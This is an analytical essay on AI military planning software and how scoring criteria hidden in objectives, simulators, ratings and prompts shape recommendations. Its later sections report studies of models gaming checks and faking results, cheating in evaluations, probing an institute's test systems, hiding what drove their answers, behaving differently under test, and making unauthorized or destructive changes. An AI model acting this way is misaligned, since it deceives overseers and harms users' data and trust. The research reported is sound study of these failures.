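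CAPE's computer systems are out of date, and Payne told the senators that recent advances in AI were especially promising for its analysis. Faster tools would let its 150 people compare many more options, but someone would still have to choose the criterion for ranking them.

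## How an AI planner gets its criterion

Since 2025 the Pentagon has been giving commanders software that drafts and compares military plans, which officers call courses of action. Like a RAND study, an AI planner needs a criterion. But the criterion may now be in an equation, a simulator, an AI company's training data or a few lines of instructions, and the commander may never see it.

### The tools in use by late 2026

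The best-known American project is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Anduril and Microsoft would also supply software, and that the commands for the Pacific and Europe would get the system first. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, described AI agents that would simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Pacific command planned to try the system that summer in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites the project and promises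 a 36 per cent cut in planning time. This vendor's figure doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

A newer project, Agent Network, began in June 2026. The Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It lists the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The office in charge became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but its programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

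If a program considers 1,000 plans and shows commanders three, it has already used its criterion to eliminate the other 997. This can happen even if, as the Pentagon stresses about Agent Network, the program does not select targets and commanders make every decision.

Staff officers can also put planning questions to general-purpose language models. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Other countries are working on similar tools. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes automating the whole planning process, ending with a step that selects the most effective plan while minimizing risk. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defense ministry and its defense research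 agency. Their proposal repeats the error McKean criticized, seeking the most effect at the least cost, with risk in place of cost.

### Five places where a criterion enters

| Where the criterion enters | Who usually sets it | What a commander or minister can read |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function of a search or reinforcement-learning program | The engineers who build it | All of it, if the engineers supply the formula and weights |
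| Score from a simulator | The simulator's developers and whoever writes the scenario | The terms of the score, but seldom the assumptions in the code |
| Ratings used to train a language model | The AI company and its raters | At most, the company's published guidelines |
| Prompt and staff template | The vendor or a staff officer | All of it, if the vendor shows the prompt, though the words may be vague |
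| Acceptance test | The service or company that runs the test | The scoring rules, if published, but often only a percentage |

An objective function is the easiest of these to inspect. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, published theirs for a small research benchmark with invented scenarios. It scores a plan as

*q* = 0.5*e* − 0.3*c* − 0.2*r*,

where *e* is effectiveness, *c* is cost and *r* is risk. A gain of three points in effectiveness therefore makes up for five points of cost. A commander who thinks that too generous can say so and change the numbers. The rule for selection can matter a great deal. When Vidra and colleagues stopped choosing the enemy's reply by this score alone and also gave weight to military doctrine, the choice changed in 56 per cent of 50 scenarios.

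A formula can count only what the simulator includes. In an Air Force experiment in 2025, software matched weapons to targets and produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human crews produced three in 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that not all of the software's options were workable. His example was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. No weighting of other factors can correct this mistake if the program has no information about clouds, or account for civilians if the simulator doesn't include them.

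Training ratings are much harder to inspect. In a common method, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a scoring model to predict which answer they will prefer. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a fast plan and 40 per cent prefer a slower one that spares civilians. The scoring model fits these ratings by giving the fast plan a score about 0.41 higher. If the company then trains its language model hard enough to earn high scores, the model will recommend the fast plan almost every time, and the officer who reads the recommendation will not learn that four raters in ten disagreed.

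Further training for military use may not remove such preferences. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three commercial models from companies with Pentagon contracts by having them lead countries in simulated conflicts. It argues that entrenched biases are hard to remove, so the risks found in commercial models could plausibly persist in military versions.

Prompts are in plain language, which can be imprecise. The prompt for COA-GPT, an Army research system, requires each plan to be "acceptable", which it defines as balancing cost and risk with the advantage gained. The Army has long used this test for plans. Officers who apply it have to decide how much risk is too much, and others can ask them why. If a language model applies the test instead, the balance comes from its training.

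### What the acceptance tests measure

The Air Force's next experiment, also in 2025, tested software that generated complete courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best software took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Richards and Arrington's *The Machine Staff* (2026) points out that the 97 per cent came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the data before its software was given the problem.

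This test measured whether a plan could work with the available fuel, forces and time. A plan that kills 300 civilians and one that kills 40 can both pass, and the test does not show which the software would recommend. This gap matters more as the number of plans grows. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the earlier experiment, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander could not read about 300 solutions per problem from each vendor, so the software has to rank them or discard most.

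*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test published by Scale AI. A language model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a mission analysis, the staff's statement of the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Another model checks the analysis against requirements written by planning experts. The analysis gains 9, 5 or 2 points for each requirement it meets, depending on the requirement's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each specified mistake.

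These weights are a criterion for choosing among AI models. Muse Spark 1.3 had the best score and got 62 per cent of the items right. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the specified mistakes, about three per brief, but ranked fifth for requirements met. A ministry that worried most about serious mistakes might therefore choose a different model from a ministry that wanted the fullest analysis. Scale AI is also Thunderforge's main contractor, so it has an interest in how people judge such tools. It did, however, release the documents, requirements and weights for others to check.

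Four qualified planners graded a sample of the same answers and agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that the model used as a judge agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using the model in place of a planner, but it also means that a high score reflects a standard on which planners often differ.

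The test also revealed a criterion that an AI company had set. A content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 partway through every brief on one crisis and four of five on another, without a refusal message. The company may have had good reasons for the filter, but a staff officer who received an incomplete brief would not have known that a rule had cut it off.

### COA-GPT's score

COA-GPT shows how a criterion can differ from the commander's order even when both are published. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built this planner at the Army Research Laboratory using GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete language model. They gave it a mission, a terrain description, the position and type of every unit, and short extracts from Army doctrine. It returned a named plan, an explanation and one command for each friendly unit. An officer could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

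The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize a place called Objective Lion East. The Army had 16 units and the enemy 17. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where the enemy mostly defended fixed positions. As they describe the score, it was

*S* = 10(*A* − *R* + *K* − *L*),

where *A* is the number of advances over bridges, *R* the number of retreats, *K* the enemy units destroyed and *L* the friendly units lost.

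All four weights are equal, so losing a tank unit cancels out destroying an infantry unit, and a unit that crosses a bridge and is then lost adds nothing. The score has no term for seizing the objective. In an invented example, one plan gets 14 units across, destroys 15 enemy units and loses 10 without reaching the objective, and it scores 190. A second plan gets 10 units across, destroys nine, loses three and takes the objective as ordered, but it scores only 160. The score also leaves out time, ammunition and civilians.

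Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 simulations for each version of COA-GPT. Without human advice, the text-only version had a higher average score than every earlier AI system in the comparison, and the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert. But every version lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggested that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the other systems and the human could adjust during the battle. Whether the losses were acceptable depends on the weight given to them.

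### AGAMOTTO's score

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes a newer Army system with a more detailed score. The system, also called AGAMOTTO, is a prototype meant to help leaders of small units plan an attack in a few hours on a single desktop computer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favors those that earn more reward. In the first tests, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village in the California desert. The program received only the squad's own coordinates and those of its objective. The table gives its rewards.

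| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Running out of time after 5,000 steps | 0 |

Some of these weights are moral judgments. If the squad kills all ten enemy soldiers and loses nine of its own, it earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5 points. If it stays where it is, it earns nothing. The program should therefore rank a victory with one survivor above no attack. A commander might agree if the village controlled the only road to a besieged town, but probably not on a routine patrol, and the same weights apply in both cases.

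The small rewards for movement also add up. Destroying the enemy squad without loss earns 9.5 points. If the program makes a decision at every step, a squad that always moves closer can earn up to 10 points without firing a shot. Even a squad that alternates between one step forward and one step back earns 3 points by the end, because the reward for a step forward is larger than the penalty for a step back. Corbett writes that the score also penalizes each step to encourage speed, but the published rewards include no such penalty.

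Training took between two and a half and four hours, within Corbett's limit of six. In the three highest-scoring versions, the squad averaged 7.75 to 8.66 points and killed nobody. Another version, which omitted the rewards for individual deaths, averaged one enemy killed and half a friendly loss per trial but earned only 2.04 points. Restoring those rewards would add about 0.2. Under AGAMOTTO's criterion, squads that never fought therefore scored far higher on an "attack to destroy" mission than one that did.

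Corbett thinks the program settled too early on routes that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. The rewards suggest that it had also learned to approach the enemy because doing so earned points. If nobody died, the squad must have earned nearly all its points that way.

Other omissions come from the simulator. Soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them, call for artillery, or send scouts ahead. No choice of weights can make the score reflect the value of a plan that depends on any of these actions. The score also leaves out civilians, although the setting is a village.

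Corbett next proposes starting from the unit leader's own plan. One method would train the program only to imitate that plan, which would make the leader's judgment, including its gaps, the criterion. Another would combine the plan with the score by giving each action a weight of e^(*A*/*λ*), where *A* is how much better than average the action looks by the score. If *A* is 1 for one action and 0 for another, the first gets 2.7 times as much weight as the second when *λ* = 1, and 148 times as much when *λ* = 0.2. The choice of *λ* largely determines whether the program follows the leader's example or the score, but few officers would recognize it as a decision about command. Corbett has not yet tested either method.

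### Four plans and three criteria

An example with invented figures shows what a commander misses by seeing only an AI planner's final recommendation. The planner has estimated the results of four plans, and everyone accepts the estimates. Under each of three possible criteria, a square kilometer of ground is worth 10 points. The "even" criterion subtracts 1 point for every death, soldier or civilian, and 5 points for every day. "Urgent" subtracts 20 points for every day instead of 5, perhaps because enemy reinforcements are on their way. "Protective" differs from "even" only in subtracting 3 points for each of the army's own deaths, perhaps because the country has no replacements.

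| Plan | Ground (sq km) | Own deaths | Days | Civilian deaths | Even | Urgent | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assault | 60 | 200 | 5 | 200 | 175 | **100** | −225 |
| Bombardment, then advance | 45 | 60 | 12 | 300 | 30 | −150 | −90 |
| Encirclement | 50 | 150 | 20 | 40 | **210** | −90 | −90 |
| Limited advance | 30 | 50 | 8 | 60 | 150 | 30 | **50** |

Each of the three criteria picks a different plan, and a reasonable government could adopt any of the criteria. If a planner reports only "encirclement, 210 points", its report hides the assumption that finishing a day sooner is worth five lives. If a day is worth more than about 7.3 lives, the direct assault is better. A commander could judge how many lives a day is worth, but can't tell from the score alone what value the planner used.

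Leaving something out of a score has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If the protective criterion omits civilian deaths, as the scores of COA-GPT and AGAMOTTO do, the bombardment wins with 210 points even though it kills more civilians than any other plan, and the recommendation looks as precise as before.

The list of plans can also leave out an option. If each of the army's own deaths subtracts 5 points instead of 3, all four plans score below zero and the best choice is not to attack. A program told to recommend one of the four will still recommend an attack. COA-GPT's prompt required a command for every friendly unit, and both available commands were forms of attack.

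### Whether language models disclose their assumptions

McNamara's critics complained that analysts hid value choices inside technical results. An officer can ask a language model to explain its recommendation, which was never possible with a table of target damage, but the explanation helps only if it describes what produced the recommendation.

Experiments outside military planning show that a model can give a plausible explanation that omits what decided its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the experiments tested the influence of hints, not value judgments.

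MA-Bench offers newer evidence from military staff work. One of its invented crises combines an American operation to protect Cuban civilians with an order to prepare plans for regime change in case the President wants them. A good brief should point out the tension between the two. Across all the crises, models met 58 per cent of the requirements whose answers appeared in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that called for an unstated judgment. At least 60 per cent of the failures on positive requirements were omissions. These results suggest that a fluent brief may leave out the conflict that the commander most needs to settle. They do not measure how often models disclose values, because many of the judgments concern facts or military technique.

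The wording of a question can also change the recommendation. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that several leading models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the same choice was phrased the opposite way. The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced these biases largely to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, the stage where companies use ratings.

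Some of the most direct military evidence dates from 2024, when Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth asked five models for free-form advice in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often altered the advice more than the ordinary randomness in the models' answers did. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports in its title a difference that could also affect acceptance tests. If a model judges war differently at a headquarters than when it appears to be under test, the test result is a poor guide to the advice the commander will get.

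A military buyer can check for such effects by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the rankings, but the check can fail. Vidra and colleagues included a setting that was supposed to frame each scenario differently, and in their first test they found that framing made no difference. They discovered that the program stored the setting but never used it when writing plans. After they fixed this, framing changed the results.

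## Cold War criterion errors in AI optimizers

An AI planner searches for the plan with the highest score, so it can repeat the criterion errors that Hitch and McKean found in studies. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, discusses COA-GPT alongside McNamara's budget system and the body counts of Vietnam. He warns that planners may again trust numbers that leave out morale, chance and the enemy's will to fight.

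He traces the body count to McNamara's rationalism, although McNamara's own analysts criticized the strategy behind it. His warning would also apply to human planners who use spreadsheets. Experiments give better evidence about AI optimizers, though most involve programming or office work. The experimenters were not testing McKean's list of errors, so the parallels with it are inferences.

### Exploiting a flawed score

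A proximate criterion fails when there is a way to score well without achieving the aim. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for such failures in 13 language models by giving each 40 multi-step computing tasks. In one task, the model had to prepare data, train a small prediction program and report how well it worked. An automatic check required a report with the right kinds of numbers and a file for the program, but it never opened that file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the check's code, made up plausible numbers, submitted an empty file and passed.

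The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero but then learned mainly from examples rather than by reinforcement. The two models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison suggests that training for reward encourages exploits but does not prove it.

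*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents the problem developing during training. A legal reasoning model learned from a proxy reward while researchers tracked its true reward separately. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Some of the model's answers filled with citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward was enough to produce this behavior, without the career incentives of an officer who inflated a body count.

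Models newer than Thaman's 13 have the same fault. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the longest software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. From the same runs, METR estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 if it counted as success, and 71, with enormous uncertainty, if the runs with cheating were left out. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

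The problem does not seem to get better or worse as AI models become more capable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which every model analyzed tried to cheat some of the time and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI names military decision-making as a field where unintended actions could have very serious consequences. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* gives a hypothetical military case in which a program learns to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

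When Thaman closed loopholes by restricting access to files and making similar changes, exploits fell from about 6.5 per cent of runs to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But designers can close only the loopholes they foresee. Hitch made the same complaint about criteria that need one constraint after another.

### Side effects outside the objective

AI agents can also produce spillovers, because a score usually covers only the assigned task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed the changes each user had authorized, and a program compared them with the changes the model made. For example, a model asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series might cancel the whole series.

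The models met the user's goal in 89 per cent of 2,211 runs and made unauthorized changes in 15 per cent. The rate among successful runs was 12.8 per cent, but that includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On clear requests, the rate among successful runs was 4.1 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of ordinary side effects. The test did not measure how much harm these changes would do.

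Success rates were a poor guide to side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. These changes were about twice as common when the target was part of a series or had related records in another program. This fits the economists' rule that a unit can safely choose alone only if its choice affects nobody else.

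*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for actual harm, such as deleted files or weakened security. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first, and that can be run again without adding them twice. A model can meet this requirement by emptying the second file, which destroys the user's data. Four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95 per cent of 150 tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without causing such harm.

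These rates don't represent everyday use, because Chen and colleagues built the collection from tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm. Human reviewers also judged 16 per cent of a sample to be invalid. The results still show that stronger models often repeat weaker models' mistakes, and that a test of task success can miss those mistakes.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, explains such effects by saying that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. A planner whose objective leaves out civilian deaths might likewise choose a plan that causes a great many of them.

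### Several agents with separate targets

Researchers routinely test single models, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the collective effects of many agents remain under-explored.

An experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) comes close to suboptimization. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity service. It could store energy, cut its demand, contribute to a shared reserve or draw on it, but it had no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents drew too much from the reserve, although the conditions would have allowed them to sustain it.

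An invented example shows how this can defeat the agents' own purposes. Ten agents share a reserve of 100 units, and whatever they leave each day grows by 20 per cent overnight, up to a limit of 100. If each takes 1.5 units a day, the reserve recovers every night and lasts indefinitely. If each takes 3, the reserve runs out on the fifth day, after each agent has received about 13.4 units. If each takes 1.5, each passes that total on the ninth day. Taking 3 therefore leaves every agent worse off by its own criterion, whereas in the earlier example of two units sharing a budget, unit 1 improved its own result while making the department's worse.

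*Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model in which two agents take turns revising a piece of work, each moving it toward its own objective. Suppose they are deciding how many brigades to hold in reserve. One agent's target is zero, the other's is ten, and each moves the number halfway to its target. The number eventually alternates between about 3.3 after the first agent's turn and 6.7 after the second's. The final number depends on which agent goes last and is unaffected by how many reserve brigades the army needs.

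### Why a wider search matters

Scale AI has described future military agents that run "millions of physics-based simulations" to find the plan most likely to win. A wider search finds better plans, but it also finds plans with larger errors in their scores.

Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest score among 10 such plans is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.2, and the highest among 1,000 is 3.24 above it, or about 4.6. Since value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, half of a high score is error on average, so the winners' true values average about 1.1 and 2.3.

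The larger search finds a better plan, but the score overstates that plan's value by 2.3 instead of 1.1. The plan is also better than the best one a staff would find by judging only ten plans with a perfect criterion, which would average 1.5. A wide search can make up for a mediocre score, as long as commanders use the score only to choose among plans.

The overstatement causes harm when commanders use the score to decide whether to act. Suppose an attack is worth the risk only if its true value is above 3. A commander shown the best of 10 plans, with a score of 2.2, will usually be right to reject it. A commander shown the best of 1,000, with a score of 4.6, will approve it, although the true value of such a plan averages only 2.3. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this overstatement an "overfitting tax". It depends on the total number of candidates,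 so spreading a search over several rounds does not necessarily reduce it.

Wider search can stop helping altogether if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves this for errors that are independent of true value and sufficiently heavier-tailed than it. As the score required for selection rises without limit, the average true value of the selected plans falls back to the average for all plans, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

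A simulator bug can have a similar effect in a search of limited size. In the table, the errors are still normal, but one plan in 1,000 is assumed to exploit a bug worth 20 extra points.

| Plans considered | Winner's average true value if there is no bug | Chance that a plan exploiting the bug wins | Winner's average true value if there is a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
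| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.0 |

With the bug, choosing from 1,000 plans instead of 100 produces a worse winner, even though the winner's average score rises from about 5 to more than 14. A buyer who tested 100 plans before accepting the software would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the bug.

Optimizing a flawed criterion can produce a worse outcome than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value, then among the highest-scoring options, true value tends to fall as the score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true value. They find that this makes no essential difference when both have light tails, but give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimization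 does harm.

### Technical remedies

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, mathematically formalizes an alternative in which the machine treats the stated objective as evidence of what people want.

The earlier example of four plans shows how this could work. When the protective criterion left out civilian deaths, the bombardment won with 210 points and killed 300 civilians, while the limited advance scored 110 and killed 60. Suppose the planner estimates a probability *p* that the commander would want to subtract a point for each civilian death. The limited advance is then better if

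110 − 60*p* > 210 − 300*p*,

or if *p* is more than about 0.42. The planner can correct for the omission without being sure that it was a mistake. But someone has to think of civilian deaths as a possible omission and supply *p*, and Wohlstetter had already joked about criteria that depend on probabilities nobody knows.

The planner could ask the commander, but current models do not do this reliably. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that models told to ask about ambiguous requests still made changes without asking in 39 per cent of the runs with such requests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that training on examples of mistakes did not teach small models to ask which contact a user meant.

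Designers can also penalize side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested whether models could change one quality of a text, such as its reading level, without altering others. Better prompts did not prevent unwanted changes. Generating several versions and picking the best reduced them but required a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate, though side effects remained.

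Another approach is to block an agent from taking actions that are hard to reverse. This suits office work better than war, where destroying the enemy's forces is a large and irreversible change. Penalizing all change would favor doing nothing, and penalizing changes selectively would require someone to decide how bad each one is, which brings back the problem of incommensurable values.

A third remedy is to limit the optimization. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the highest-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the planner with the simulator bug considers 1,000 plans and picks at random from the best 100. About one of these will exploit the bug, so the chance of choosing such a plan falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The chosen plan's true value averages about 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the top-scoring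 plan. Without the bug, the top-scoring plan would average 2.3, so random selection would give up nearly half the possible gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the protection also depends on drawing the options from a trusted source with a low average error.

Other limits on optimization work only against some errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares methods in an exact model with five possible outputs. Choosing the highest-scoring output from larger and larger samples first raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it toward 0.10. Under a more restricted method, true reward ended at 0.60 with one flawed score but fell to 0.04 with another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a common penalty for moving a model far from its original behavior does not solve the problem when errors in the score have heavy tails.

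*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a very capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, but a designer would have to find that amount without being able to measure the true objective.

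A system that learns from human judgments does not need a written formula, but it can learn to satisfy the judges instead of doing the task. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, describes an older experiment in which people watched a robot arm through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. An officer who rates plans before a battle has a similar problem, because he can see only whether a plan looks sound.

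Models trained to predict human ratings add errors of their own. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight such models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the rating. The models rated the good answer higher 68 to 84 per cent of the time. Even at 84 per cent, if the errors were independent, a good plan compared with ten such rivals would have a 17 per cent chance of beating them all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which stronger optimization kept raising the predicted rating while the true score peaked and then fell. The "true" score came from another model standing in for people, so the study did not show when human approval itself would fall.

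### Where the analogy fails

AI planners differ from RAND's analysts mainly in that they can take actions nobody listed. Paxson's team compared some 400,000 options, but they had chosen the variables themselves, so every option was a bomber carrying a bomb. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

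Cold War officers also had months to dispute a study, as Kenney's staff did with Paxson's. Officers today can debate the criteria of a system like Agent Network before a war, but during the fighting it offers options within seconds, and they may have time only to accept or reject them.

Paxson also stated the main assumptions of his study, but a trained model comes with no such list, and questioning the model is a poor substitute. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called those attempts wrong less than half the time.

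The main advantage of AI planners is that they can repeat a study quickly. Paxson's study took about three years. At the speed of the software in the Air Force's first 2025 experiment, a planner could generate 1,000 options under each of three criteria in a total of 40 minutes. Because it could repeat the whole search for each criterion, it could recover a good plan that another criterion had eliminated early. If different plans rank first under different criteria, the commander can see which value judgment decides the choice. This helps only if someone asks for the rival criteria, and it cannot correct a simulator that is wrong in all three searches.

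Some models can now also help check the simulator. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) inserted flaws into a simulator used to compare computer system designs and gave 13 models 29 pairs of problems. In each pair, the flaw changed the simulator's predictions for both problems but changed which design came out best for only one. Paxson's overstated bomber losses had also raised the question of whether an error in the predictions changes the choice of design.

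Most models were almost perfect with the correct simulator. Always following the flawed one would give the right answer half the time, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 scored only 66 and 67 per cent with it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well with the flawed simulator as with the correct one. Models that recognized a flaw often still could not judge whether it mattered. Hwang and colleagues could grade the answers because they had the correct simulator, which nobody has for a future war.
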